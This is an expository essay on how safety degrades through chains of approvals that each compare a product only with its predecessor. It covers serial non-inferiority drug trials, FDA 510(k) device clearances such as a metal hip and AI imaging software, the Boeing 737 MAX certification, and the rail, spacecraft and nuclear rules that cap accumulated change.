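A trial estimates the comparator's effect with some error, and careful analysts allow for that error when they judge the next drug. Everson-Stewart and Emerson illustrate this with two lung cancer drugs, docetaxel and pemetrexed. In an earlier trial, patients without docetaxel had died at 1.78 times the rate of patients who received it, with a confidence interval from 1.14 to 2.86. If we treated 1.78 as exact, we would judge pemetrexed better than placebo as long as patients on it died at less than 1.78 times the rate of patients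 on docetaxel. Using the cautious end of the interval lowers this limit to 1.14, and requiring pemetrexed to keep half of docetaxel's effect lowers it to about 1.07.

In a chain, the uncertainty grows with each new comparator. With 100 events per trial, the standard error of the fifth drug's estimated advantage over placebo is larger than the first drug's effect. Under a correct analysis, drugs therefore need better results as the chain gets longer, which is part of the reason bio-creep was rare under good conditions.

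Everson-Stewart and Emerson repeated the simulations with an analysis that ignored this uncertainty. With a fixed pool and a falling responsive share, the worst result rose from 16% to 31% of sequences. With a moving pool, it rose from 23% to 44% in their results table, although their text gives the worst case as 48%. A safety reviewer makes the same mistake by recording an earlier version as "safe" without recording how strong the evidence was.

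### An inflated first result

To find out what went wrong in the failed sequences, Everson-Stewart and Emerson examined one setting, with the middle pool, a medium spread, small trials and a falling responsive share. Only 19 of the 1,000 sequences approved an ineffective drug. The earliest of these approvals came in trial 5, the median was trial 9, and 7 of the 19 came in trial 11. An audit of only the first four trials in every sequence would have found none of them.

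Sequences that later approved an ineffective drug tended to begin with a larger overestimate than the others. The first drug's true effect was 0.405 on the logarithmic scale. The first trial's estimate averaged 0.658 in these sequences and 0.553 in the others. In the two sequences that approved a harmful drug, it averaged 0.772.

Overestimating the first drug's effect matters because the retention rule bases the margin on that estimate. Half of 0.658 is 0.329, and subtracting that from the true effect of 0.405 leaves 0.076, a hazard ratio of 1.08. A single drug at the edge of the margin could therefore be ineffective, even though it appeared to keep half of the first drug's benefit. An overestimate also makes later approvals easier. The failed sequences ended with 6.9 approved drugs on average, compared with 3.6 in the others.

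Even in the sequences without failures, the average starting estimate was well above the true value. Everson-Stewart and Emerson do not explain this, but the gap is about what we would expect if a chain began only when the first trial's result was statistically significant. In a trial this small, the first drug reaches significance only about half the time, mostly when chance makes it look better than it is. Developers of other products may face a similar bias, because a version becomes the baseline only after it has passed its assessment. Some versions pass partly through luck, and the resulting overestimate carries over into every later comparison.

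### How reassuring the simulation is

Everson-Stewart and Emerson conclude that bio-creep is rare if drug effects stay constant, the margin is reasonable and the analysis is sound. This is good evidence that a chain of comparisons need not fail, even after ten links. They also found the chain hard to exploit, since the results barely changed when they always chose the comparator that gave a useless drug its best chance of approval. A drug late in the chain often had an inflated estimate, which would help the next candidate, but the estimate was also very uncertain, which would hurt that candidate.

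Their definition of failure was lenient, however, because a drug could lose most of the original benefit and still count as effective. *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) used a stricter definition, counting an approval as harmful if the new drug kept less than a set proportion of the comparator's effect. For example, using a pneumonia antibiotic that is much worse than the best one available can lead to deaths, even if it is better than nothing. By this definition, the risk could be high even with constant effects, and it did depend on how regulators chose the comparator. Safety reviewers usually need the stricter definition, since a system can be far better than the worst imaginable one and still be unacceptable.

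### Evidence from real trials

*Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) collected results from 63 non-inferiority trials registered between 2000 and 2007. On average, the new treatments did better than the old ones, so Beryl and Vach concluded that a decline was "not imminent, at least on average". *Secondary Analysis of a Systematic Review*, by Komorowski, Bai and colleagues, looked for signs of erosion in 32 trials of antifungal drugs. They found that the risk was uncommon, but warned that the sample was small and many of the trials were open to bias.

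In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) simulated 174 real trials 10,000 times each, using the trials' actual margins and sample sizes. They assumed that 69% of new treatments were at least slightly worse than the old ones. In the median trial, a treatment that passed had a 56% chance of being worse. Averaged over all the trials, testing reduced the share of worse treatments only from 69% to 52%. Researchers were more careful when the main outcome was death. In those trials, the median chance that a passing treatment was worse was 41%, compared with 58% in trials with other outcomes.

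These percentages depend heavily on the assumed 69%. If only half of new treatments were worse, an average of 36% of those that passed would be worse. Gladstone and Vach acknowledge that the average difference between new and old treatments in real trials seems to be close to zero, which fits the more optimistic assumption. Their study shows that many margins would give little protection if developers began to test worse treatments. So far, the quality of the candidates may have done more than the margins to prevent bio-creep.

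Careless trials weaken the margins further. Mo and colleagues point out that if 10% of patients in each group take the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. The mixing makes the two groups' results more alike, and other flaws have the same effect. Where malaria is common, for instance, many adults recover without effective medicine, so a trial in adults can make a poor drug look excellent.

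Mo and colleagues also simulated a chain of four treatments that were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original. If 30% of patients in each trial switched groups, the last treatment had a 7% chance of becoming the new standard. Such sloppiness helps a developer's case in a non-inferiority trial, whereas a developer trying to show that a drug is better has good reason to avoid it because it hides real benefits.

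### What regulators and researchers now ask for

The European Medicines Agency released its draft guideline for consultation in November 2025. Several of its requirements would make a long chain difficult to build, though the draft does not use the term bio-creep. The agency expects robust evidence that the comparator works and a precise estimate of how well, normally from past randomized trials against placebo. A developer without such evidence would need to provide a thorough justification. Fleming (2008), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, had already set out similar conditions, and also wrote that the comparator's effect should be large and the earlier estimates relevant to the new trial.

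This amounts to an anchored comparison, but the agency warns that the anchor can become outdated because medical care may have changed since an older comparator's placebo trials. It therefore advises that developers normally require the new drug to preserve a fraction of the comparator's effect "clearly larger than 0%", and use a stricter margin if they already expect the constancy assumption to fail. *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (2025) notes that the traditional form of the method Everson-Stewart and Emerson used controls false approvals only if the constancy assumption holds, while a method that fixes the margin in advance from past trials tolerates some departures from it.

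The demand for placebo evidence conflicts with the reason for using these trials. Some drugs prevent migraine by blocking a signaling molecule called CGRP. *A victim of its own progress* (Lev, Borovoi and colleagues, 2026) argues that these drugs work so well that giving patients with frequent migraine a placebo for 12 to 24 weeks is often no longer ethical. But about 21% of patients on placebo in migraine prevention trials improve by at least half, and this share varies widely between trials. In a trial without a placebo group, two drugs might look equally good because neither did much.

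Lev and colleagues write that the risk of bio-creep among CGRP drugs "is not theoretical", although they don't present measurements of a decline. They want developers to base margins at least partly on the comparator's own placebo trials. They also suggest three-group trials in which some patients briefly receive a placebo. This would repeat part of the full assessment with less burden on patients.

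### Where the comparison with engineered systems stops

Drug candidates are usually separate molecules, and in most of the simulations their effects were independent of the comparator's. A new version of a machine or program, however, inherits most of its predecessor's design, including its faults. The moving pool therefore models engineered systems more closely, so the low failure rates from the fixed pools may not apply to them.

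Developers can also change software much faster than drugs. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated updates to a diagnostic program using a margin of 5 percentage points. Each proposed update made one measure of accuracy 2.5 points worse and another 1.25 points better, alternating which one got worse. When reviewers compared each update only with the last approved version, they approved about ten versions over 200 rounds, and both measures fell from about 0.79 to 0.72. Comparing updates with the original version kept both at about 0.78.

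Feng and colleagues conclude that the risk of bio-creep is higher for such software than for drugs. They mostly assumed that the patients stayed the same, and *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the guarantees of methods like theirs depend on this assumption.

A software developer who has kept an old version can run it on today's test cases, often cheaply and without denying anyone treatment. This directly checks whether the old version still performs as it did when reviewers assessed it. A drug developer can make the same check only by including a placebo group in a new trial.

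Drug trials also measure outcomes that are common enough to count. Even the smallest trials in Everson-Stewart and Emerson's simulation recorded 100 events. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart-treatment trials, raises the concern of bio-creep for stents and replacement valves when manufacturers test each generation only against the one before. Researchers in those trials can still count heart attacks and deaths. Engineers who compare two versions of an aircraft can't wait for 100 crashes, so they have to judge similarity from the design, tests of its parts and the record of earlier models.

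## Medical devices and aircraft approved by descent

In the US, medical devices usually reach patients through a similarity argument. The manufacturer tells the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device for sale. This route is called 510(k), after the section of the law that requires manufacturers to notify the FDA. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014) reports that about 98% of the devices that need review before sale take this route. In the 2013 fiscal year, the FDA cleared 2,895 devices this way and approved 44 through premarket approval, the stricter route for the riskiest devices.

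### How a device inherits its clearance

Congress created the route in 1976 and expected it to be temporary. The law sorted devices into three classes by risk, from toothbrushes in Class I through infusion pumps in Class II to the most dangerous devices in Class III. Devices already on sale could stay on the market while the FDA classified them. Congress also admitted new devices that were equivalent to these, so that the older devices didn't gain an unfair advantage. The FDA then began to accept comparisons with devices it had itself cleared by comparison, a practice called piggybacking. Congress wrote this practice into law in 1990, and since then a manufacturer hasn't had to trace its device back to anything sold before 1976.

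A new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. If its technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate, and the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions. Shapiro gives an example from FDA guidance of two devices that hold a patient's airway open. One goes into the throat and moves the soft tissue mechanically. The other pulls the tissue forward from outside, with a vacuum on the jaw and neck. They have the same purpose, but the vacuum also acts on nerves and blood vessels in the neck, so the FDA would reject the comparison.

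Manufacturers otherwise have a wide choice of predicates. The Institute of Medicine's *The 510(k) Clearance Process* (2011), a review requested by the FDA, points out that the predicate doesn't have to be the best device of its kind, or even still be on sale. The FDA estimated that 29% of the devices it had cleared had never been sold or had left the market. Nobody knew how many had left the market because they worked badly, but all could still serve as predicates. A device loses that role only if the FDA removes it from the market or a court rules against it, so a manufacturer's voluntary recall isn't enough.

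Some submissions used "split" predicates, taking the intended use from one device and the technology from another. The new device could then match neither predicate in both respects. Manufacturers may also alter a cleared device without a new submission if they judge the changes too minor to matter. The Institute of Medicine's committee warned that this can lead to device "creep", in which the product on sale comes to differ significantly from the one the FDA cleared. Small, unrecorded changes can therefore accumulate between one clearance and the next.

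The recorded chains are also hard to follow. Shapiro sampled 200 clearances from 2013 and 2014 and found that the median predicate was 53 months old. If every link spanned 53 months, a device cleared in 2014 would be eight or nine links away from 1976. In *Mapping the Predicate Chain of 510(k) Devices* (2021), the consultant Omar Robles tried to trace the actual ancestries of 532 orthopedic devices that the FDA cleared in 2020. All their direct predicates had come through 510(k). Three links back, Robles found more than 3,400 different devices, of which fewer than 1% dated from before 1976 and fewer than 3% had gone through premarket approval. Robles could follow every branch through four links for only 9% of the 532 devices, because older records often don't name the predicates.

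The Institute of Medicine's committee found that the FDA's data systems also couldn't trace the decisions on which the agency's current clearances rested. Years later, *Harmonizing Safety and Speed* (2024) still relied on a custom text-mining program to find predicates in the summary documents, because no public database linked devices to their predicates.

### The ancestors of a metal hip

In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the ancestry of DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup, through 95 devices and more than five decades. They used FDA files, some of which they requested under freedom of information law. The ancestors included 52 versions of the cup side of the joint and 15 femoral heads and sleeves, which belong to the ball side. Manufacturers could claim equivalence to pieces of earlier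 devices, so the parts of a single hip could descend from different products.

The FDA cleared the ASR XL in July 2008 without a clinical study. Two months later, Australia's joint registry reported that patients who had the device needed repeat surgery unusually often. DePuy withdrew it in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients with the device needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy withdrew the device worldwide that year.

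A trial of the final device could have revealed the problem, regardless of how many predecessors the device had. If 200 patients had received the ASR XL and 200 had received ordinary hips, about 26 in the first group and 6 in the second would have needed repeat surgery within five years. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance. Ardaugh and colleagues, quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, write that the excess was evident in the Australian registry after nine months. A trial of this size would probably have needed longer, because a registry covers far more patients.

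Even if DePuy had compared the ASR XL directly with a thoroughly tested hip, reviewers could still have missed the fault if the comparison was made only on paper and in the laboratory. The chain of 95 earlier devices made the lack of clinical evidence harder to notice, because a reviewer could easily suppose that somebody had studied this kind of hip in patients. The law didn't require anyone to check.

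Metal-on-metal hips were Class III devices. Congress had meant such devices to go through premarket approval, but the FDA hadn't finished moving them there, and at the end of 2012, 19 types could still use 510(k). Shapiro calls this a transitional problem that shouldn't count against equivalence review for ordinary devices. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2013) quotes Redberg as warning that even premarket approval doesn't always involve randomized trials.

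Surgical mesh is harder to dismiss as an exception, because the FDA put it in Class II. Kessler and Phillips (2010), in *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, counted 547 mesh clearances in 34 years. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* looked for evidence on the 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two dated from before 1976, and the FDA's database had no information on their safety. Summaries for six others were missing. The remaining three summaries mentioned laboratory tests without giving results, and none contained clinical data. The FDA may have seen evidence that isn't in the public summaries. But one of the pre-1976 products, Mersilene Mesh, had 183 descendants, so any gap in the evidence about it could affect many products.

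The FDA can break such a chain by requiring full assessments of products already on sale. In 2014 it proposed moving mesh for vaginal repair of pelvic organ prolapse into Class III, which would require the makers to apply for premarket approval, but surgeons had already put the mesh into patients.

### The case for equivalence review

The Institute of Medicine's committee concluded that a 510(k) clearance establishes only that a new device is equivalent to an older one "whose safety and effectiveness may never have been assessed". Premarket approval, by contrast, evaluates whether a device is reasonably safe and effective. The committee thought no reform could turn the 510(k) process into a safety review while any previously cleared device could be the standard, and it recommended replacing the process. It didn't estimate how much harm the process had done, but it wrote that it saw no public-health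 crisis and was not suggesting that any cleared device was unsafe.

Shapiro, a Washington lawyer, replies that the committee was describing the law of 1976. Since 1990, manufacturers whose technology differs from the predicate's have had to show that their device is at least as safe and effective, and submissions can include thousands of pages of laboratory, animal and clinical data. FDA reviewers also routinely ask about problems found in predicates, and the agency has rescinded about 100 clearances. Shapiro likens the system to common law, in which judges build on earlier decisions instead of deciding each question from scratch. In premarket approval, by contrast, the FDA generally can't use what it learned from another company's application without that company's permission.

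Performance data makes a chain stronger. If every new hip implant has to pass the same fatigue test at the same load, its strength no longer depends on its predicate's strength, and small losses can't add up. But some outcomes appear only in patients, and the FDA asks for clinical data in fewer than 10% of the submissions that its main device office reviews. In the others, the claim that a device is "at least as safe" as its predicate is based on laboratory and animal tests and on descriptions of the design. Those tests may measure wear accurately without predicting how many people will need a second operation.

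The comparison with common law is also limited because a higher court can overrule a bad precedent after hearing new arguments, whereas nobody has to reopen an old clearance when a new device relies on it. Kessler and Phillips describe a different approach in the European Union, where each device has to meet a set of "essential principles" without comparison to products already on sale. They still defend 510(k), noting that manufacturers now rarely use predicates from before 1976, a fact critics tend to overlook. Newer predicates reduce the concern about outdated technology, but they also put more links between a device and the start of its chain.

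### How much of the harm comes from predicates

Two research teams published studies of predicates and recalls in January 2023. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia and colleagues, 2023) starts from 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. A Class I recall is the FDA's most serious kind, for products with a high probability of causing serious harm or death, and is unrelated to the Class I device category. Kadakia and colleagues could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, 56 of which (44%) had relied on a predicate that also had a Class I recall. Devices descended from recalled predicates had 6.4 times the risk of a later Class I recall compared with matched controls (confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

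If the recalled predicates caused all of this extra risk, a risk 6.4 times as high would mean that they caused about 84% of the recalls among the 56 devices. That is 47 devices, or 37% of the 127. The estimate is generous because a device and its predicate usually belong to the same product family, and some families, such as devices that keep patients alive, have more ways to cause serious harm. Matching may not remove all of that difference. A specialist quoted by RAPS (2023) objected that a recall can also result from unforeseen circumstances or a later change to a device that was sound when the FDA cleared it.

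*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart and colleagues, 2023) gives a much smaller figure. It covers 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, of which manufacturers had recalled 4,007 by the end of 2020. The chance of a recall was 9.3 percentage points higher if a device's predicates had three or more ongoing recalls. But only 0.8% of devices, or about 280, had such predicates, so they would account for about 26 extra recalled devices, less than 1% of the 4,007. The two estimates differ so much partly because Everhart and colleagues also counted less serious recalls, and because my estimate covers only the devices with the worst predicates.

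Both figures concern faults that a device may have inherited from a recalled predicate. Neither team measured how much a device differed from its last fully assessed ancestor, so their results can't establish how much harm cumulative drift causes.

Everhart and colleagues found that devices had slightly fewer recalls when their newest predicate was older, which bears on the choice of baseline. One possible explanation is that when a predicate has been in use for years, its faults have had time to emerge. Another is that older predicates are more common for simple products that seldom change, such as condoms, which would have few recalls anyway.

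Most cleared devices do well by this measure. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin and colleagues, 2021) puts the chance of any recall within nine years at 12.6% for devices cleared through 510(k) and 32.0% for those with premarket approval. For Class I recalls, the figures are 0.9% and 5.8%. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026), which covers a lower-risk field, found that 6.2% of 3,194 cleared devices had a recall and 0.3% had a Class I recall. The riskiest products go through premarket approval, so these numbers don't mean that comparison is a better test. They do support Shapiro's view that unsafe devices are the exception, although a device can perform poorly for years without a recall.

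Incremental change is also a problem for devices that began with a full assessment. Manufacturers modify them through supplements to the original approval. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* reports that each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. Some of those supplements may have been fixes for devices that already had problems.

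The evidence on limited testing at a single link is more direct. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* checked every AI device the FDA had cleared against the recall database in November 2024. According to the summary in *PROACTIVE-AI*, devices without reported clinical validation had significantly more recalls per device than those with it. However, more testing doesn't guarantee success. RAPS reports that Mooghali and colleagues studied 193 high-risk devices with premarket approval and found that most features of the devices and their studies didn't predict recalls. On present evidence, missing clinical data explains more of the known failures than chain length does, but researchers have barely tried to measure the effect of chain length.

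### AI devices whose purpose changed

Most medical AI programs reach the US market through 510(k), and their chains of ancestors can move from one disease to another. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024) traced the ancestry of 98 programs that help doctors read medical images. They found no mismatch in function between 73 of the programs and their ancestors. The other 25 descend from two programs, OsteoDetect and QuantX, and some of their lineages changed purpose.

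| Original device | Later predicate | Devices further down the chain |
|---|---|---|
| OsteoDetect: bone fractures | Transpara: breast lesions | Eight programs for breast lesions and one for prostate cancer |
| OsteoDetect: bone fractures | BoneView: bone fractures | Critical Care: collapsed lungs |
| QuantX: breast lesions | Koios DS for Breast: breast lesions on ultrasound | EchoGo Pro: coronary artery disease on ultrasound |

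EchoGo Pro and its predicate both analyze ultrasound images. Like the tinted windows in Walton's car example, this shared feature is a poor reason to expect that a program will recognize heart disease because an earlier one recognized breast lesions. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* calls such repeated small shifts in technology, or in the part of the body a device is for, "predicate creep."

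The manufacturer still has to submit performance data for a program with a new purpose, and tests on heart patients would directly support a heart program. But outsiders can rarely check this evidence. Youssef and colleagues found peer-reviewed publications on only 13 of the 98 programs, and the public summaries of 56 didn't explain how the developers had decided which answers were right. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers 691 devices authorized through 2023, lists only six randomized trials.

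In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), Muehlematter and colleagues report that more than a third of the AI-based devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 had a direct predicate without AI. In radiology, the devices' tasks often changed along the chain of predicates. So far, though, they have found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself.

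The chains are also growing quickly. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined all 168 such devices authorized in 2024. Of these, 159 came through 510(k), citing 141 different main predicates. Of those predicates, 137 had also come through 510(k) and four through De Novo review, in which the FDA assesses a new kind of moderate-risk device that has no predicate. The median predicate was 2.2 years old, less than half the age in Shapiro's sample of ordinary devices. At that rate, a chain gains four or five links in a decade.

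### The Boeing 737 and the rules of 1967

Aircraft designs have lineages too, but regulators check each new version much more closely. The FAA approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. A manufacturer that changes the design can apply to amend the certificate instead of seeking a new one, and the aircraft may then keep some of its ancestor's safety requirements.

The FAA tightened this arrangement because of cumulative drift. In its 2000 rule, *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*, the agency observed that manufacturers were designing fewer new aircraft and making more changes to old ones. According to a 2013 FAA notice, the agency adopted the rule because small approved changes had added up until products differed significantly from the originals.

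Under this changed product rule, which is section 21.101 of the federal aviation regulations, a change and the areas it affects must normally meet the requirements in force when the manufacturer applies. The eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, the official online text, lists three main exceptions. An older version of a requirement may apply if:

- the FAA finds that the change isn't significant;
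- the change doesn't affect the part of the aircraft in question; or
- meeting the newer version would add little to safety or be impractical.

The older version of the requirements generally can't be earlier than the one in the existing certificate. If a manufacturer fits new engines, for example, the engines and the structure that carries them may have to meet current requirements, while an unaffected door stays under the old ones.

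The FAA must consider a design change together with all previous relevant design changes when deciding whether it is significant. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid newer requirements just by dividing a large redesign into small steps. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or if the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold. The eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires the manufacturer to apply for a new certificate if a change is extensive enough to need a substantially complete investigation. The 510(k) route has no comparable test of total change.

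But the rule limits what the manufacturer has to examine. The 2000 version required applicants to show that the "changed product" met the applicable standards, and the FAA changed that wording in 2012. According to the 2013 notice, the purpose is to evaluate the change and its effect on the product rather than recertify the whole product. The FAA considers the accumulated changes when it chooses the requirements, but the applicant then shows compliance mainly for the latest change.

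The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. In March 2017 it approved the first model of the fourth generation, the 737 MAX, by amending that certificate, with the previous generation as the starting point. The MAX had new engines, a modified structure to carry them, new wingtips and new flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, MCAS responded to false sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

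### Changes reviewed one at a time

The FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) shows that some of the MAX's design requirements dated from 1967, some from Boeing's application in 2012 and some from the years between. Boeing had also chosen to meet a few requirements newer than 2012.

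The review team concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the changed product rule, and that the rule worked for discrete changes but did not adequately address "cumulative effects, system integration, and human factors issues". The rule required an assessment of each change and the areas it affected, but no analysis of interactions across the whole aircraft. Ten changes can interact in 45 pairs, and twenty in 190. Most pairs will be harmless, but someone has to check for harmful ones.

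Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then adapted it during development to stop the nose from rising too far at low speed. In a letter introducing the findings, the team's chair, Christopher Hart, says it went from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". He asks whether poor communication was one reason nobody dealt with the possible consequences. The software's effects also depended on the pilots, who might face several alarms at once and a failure they had never met in training. According to the review, as quoted by Reuters, MCAS was not evaluated "as a complete and integrated function" in the certification documents.

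The changed product rule is only part of the explanation. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports the panel's finding that the FAA was too little involved in the work and didn't know enough about MCAS to judge it properly. The panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. Those failings could have let a dangerous system into a completely new aircraft too. The process usually works well, since airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over the previous five years.

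The reviewers recommended assessing how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its pilots and maintenance crews. They also wanted criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety improvements and needs a new certificate. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems and directed the agency to work with other countries' regulators on reforming the approval of changed aircraft. It also set a deadline after which the FAA could not certify new airliners without modern crew-alerting systems. Two more MAX models missed that deadline, and in December 2022 Congress exempted them on the condition that Boeing make other safety improvements.

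The central test, the rule on what makes a change significant, had the same wording in August 2026 as in the 2019 Code of Federal Regulations. The FAA can still apply the rule more strictly through guidance, but the regulation doesn't require the whole-aircraft analysis that the reviewers wanted.

The hip and the MAX call for different remedies. The ASR XL descended from a long line of earlier devices but had no clinical study, so testing it in patients would have supplied the missing evidence. The 737 had flown for decades, and engineers had tested the parts of the MAX in detail, but evidence was missing on how the parts and the pilots would behave together. Shapiro defends 510(k) partly by arguing that reviewers can usually separate a device's safety into elements such as sterility, strength and electrical safety. This is reasonable for a simple implant, but less so for a machine whose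 software acts on sensor readings while a person tries to control it. Even an anchored comparison with the 737 of 1967 could have missed the danger if reviewers had assessed the longer list of differences one at a time.

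## Rules that limit accumulated change

The FDA does not limit how far a line of cleared devices can drift from the first one, but it does limit how much a manufacturer can change a single device before applying again. Comparable rules apply to railways, spacecraft and nuclear plants. They work in quite different ways, and some would allow an unacceptable version.

### Comparing with the last assessed version

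The most direct rule is to require anchored comparisons. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) comes close to this for software in medical devices. A manufacturer needs a new clearance if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". Many bug fixes don't meet that threshold, so the manufacturer can release them after recording its reasons. Each time, it should compare the modified device with the one in its most recent clearance. If the changes since then add up to a significant effect, it should submit a new 510(k), even if the latest change is trivial.

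When the manufacturer makes a new submission, it should also describe the smaller changes it has already released, if they affect details that a first submission would have covered. For example, it should mention a reworded warning label but needn't mention a new printer driver. FDA reviewers therefore see much of the accumulated change.

The guidance is weak because it measures change from the most recently cleared device, which may never have had a full assessment itself. Each clearance also resets the baseline, so a manufacturer can let its software drift up to the threshold, win clearance because the result resembles some predicate, and then let it drift again. The guidance thus addresses the "creep" that the Institute of Medicine's committee described between one clearance and the next, but not across a chain of clearances. It is also nonbinding, and the manufacturer makes the first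 judgment about whether its changes have crossed the threshold.

### Barring references accepted by similarity

Before a battery or a radio flies on a spacecraft, engineers have to qualify it by showing that its design can survive launch and orbit with some margin. Qualification tests are expensive, so engineers sometimes accept a unit because it resembles one they have already qualified. *Flight Unit Qualification Guidelines* (Welch, 2010), which US agencies and contractors developed together, allows this only if the earlier unit itself passed qualification tests. A unit accepted by similarity can't serve as the reference for another, so a chain can't extend beyond one link.

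The guide also requires the reference unit to have passed its functional tests after the shaking and heating, without waivers for poor performance. Both units must come from the same manufacturer and the same facility. Moving a production line to another building requires requalification, even if nobody meant to change the process.

The reference must also have withstood conditions at least as severe as those the new unit will face, and for at least as long. This limits drift better than requiring similar conditions does, because if A's conditions fall within B's, and B's fall within C's, then A's fall within C's. Even a long chain of comparisons therefore stays within the range of the original tests. The guide can't apply this rule to everything, however, because designs may differ in minor ways, such as substituted parts, and experts have to judge whether those differences matter.

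This caution is justified because, as The Aerospace Corporation (2009) reports, mission failures are often traced to wrong assumptions about reused hardware.

The drawback of this rule is that few units qualify by similarity alone. Welch calls such cases uncommon, because suppliers stop making parts, factories move and missions differ. For other units, engineers keep most of the old evidence and run extra tests on the differences. The rule is weakest in these hybrid cases. If a review board treats a unit with old data and one new vibration test as fully tested, the next unit can be qualified by similarity to it, and the chain starts growing again.

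The guide also has a rule for context drift. If forecasts of the flight conditions worsen until less than half of the original margin remains, engineers should requalify the unit, even though the unit hasn't changed.

### Adding up the changes judged insignificant

Under the European rail regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2013), a company that wants to change part of a railway usually decides for itself whether the change is significant. A significant change requires a full risk management process and an independent assessor, while an insignificant one only requires the company to keep a record of its reasons. Companies therefore have an incentive to split a large change into small ones.

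The regulation limits accumulated change with a criterion called additionality. The company must take into account all recent safety-related changes to the same system that it judged not significant. An introductory paragraph specifies that the period starts with the last full risk management process, or with the date the regulation took effect if that is later, and that the company assesses whether all the changes together are significant.

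A similar rule applies to hazards within a single assessment. Engineers may set aside a hazard if its risk is too small to justify any safety measure, but the combined risk of all such hazards must not exceed a defined share of the overall risk. Without that cap, if 200 hazards each contributed half a percent of the risk, engineers could set aside all of them.

Additionality has no numerical threshold, and the company proposing the change adds up the changes itself. If it concludes that the total is still insignificant, the regulation does not require an independent assessor to check this beforehand. National safety authorities supervise how companies apply the regulation, and companies report on their decisions each year, but this oversight mostly comes after the decisions are made. The introductory paragraph also refers to changes to the "same part" of the system, so a company might never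 add a change in the signals to a change in the brakes, although the 737 MAX showed how dangerous interactions between separately reviewed changes can be.

US federal regulations set a threshold for each change to a nuclear plant. Section 50.59, in the eCFR, requires a license amendment for a change that causes "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident covered by the plant's safety report. The baseline is the report "as updated", so as operators revise it to match the plant, increases from earlier changes can become part of the baseline for the next one.

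These increases can be real. While drafting the rule, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1999) took "minimal" to mean more than negligible. Its advisory committee on reactor safety then questioned a proposal to count a 10 percent increase in an accident's consequences as minimal. In a letter published by the NRC, the committee asked for an explanation of how margins would be preserved if this allowance were used often. Some members thought the worry was overblown, because a fixed guideline value limited both the cumulative increase and each individual one.

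The effect of the 10 percent rule depends on what the percentage is measured against. Take the hazard score from the earlier example, which starts at 20 with a limit of 35. If each change may add 10 percent of the current score, the sixth change can take it past the limit. If each change may use up 10 percent of the remaining distance to the limit, the score can rise only to just under 30 after ten changes and can never reach 35.

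The commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers changes that operators justify with risk calculations, and it limits both the risk each change adds and the plant's total risk. The commission will consider a change that raises the chance of reactor core damage by up to 1 in 100,000 per year, but for all except the smallest increases, the plant's total must stay below 1 in 10,000 per year. The guide also calls for tracking the cumulative effect of successive changes, since many very small increases could otherwise go unnoticed.

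### Requiring the reference to merit approval today

When a company justifies a new system by comparing it with one already in service, the rail regulation also requires that the older system still qualify for approval today. The same condition would prevent a manufacturer from justifying a new implant by comparing it with an old one that had performed badly. The 510(k) process, by contrast, lets a device serve as a predicate even after a voluntary recall.

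But a long chain can satisfy this condition if each member in turn would still win approval. The condition also adds nothing if someone judges whether the reference would win approval by comparing it with an even older system.

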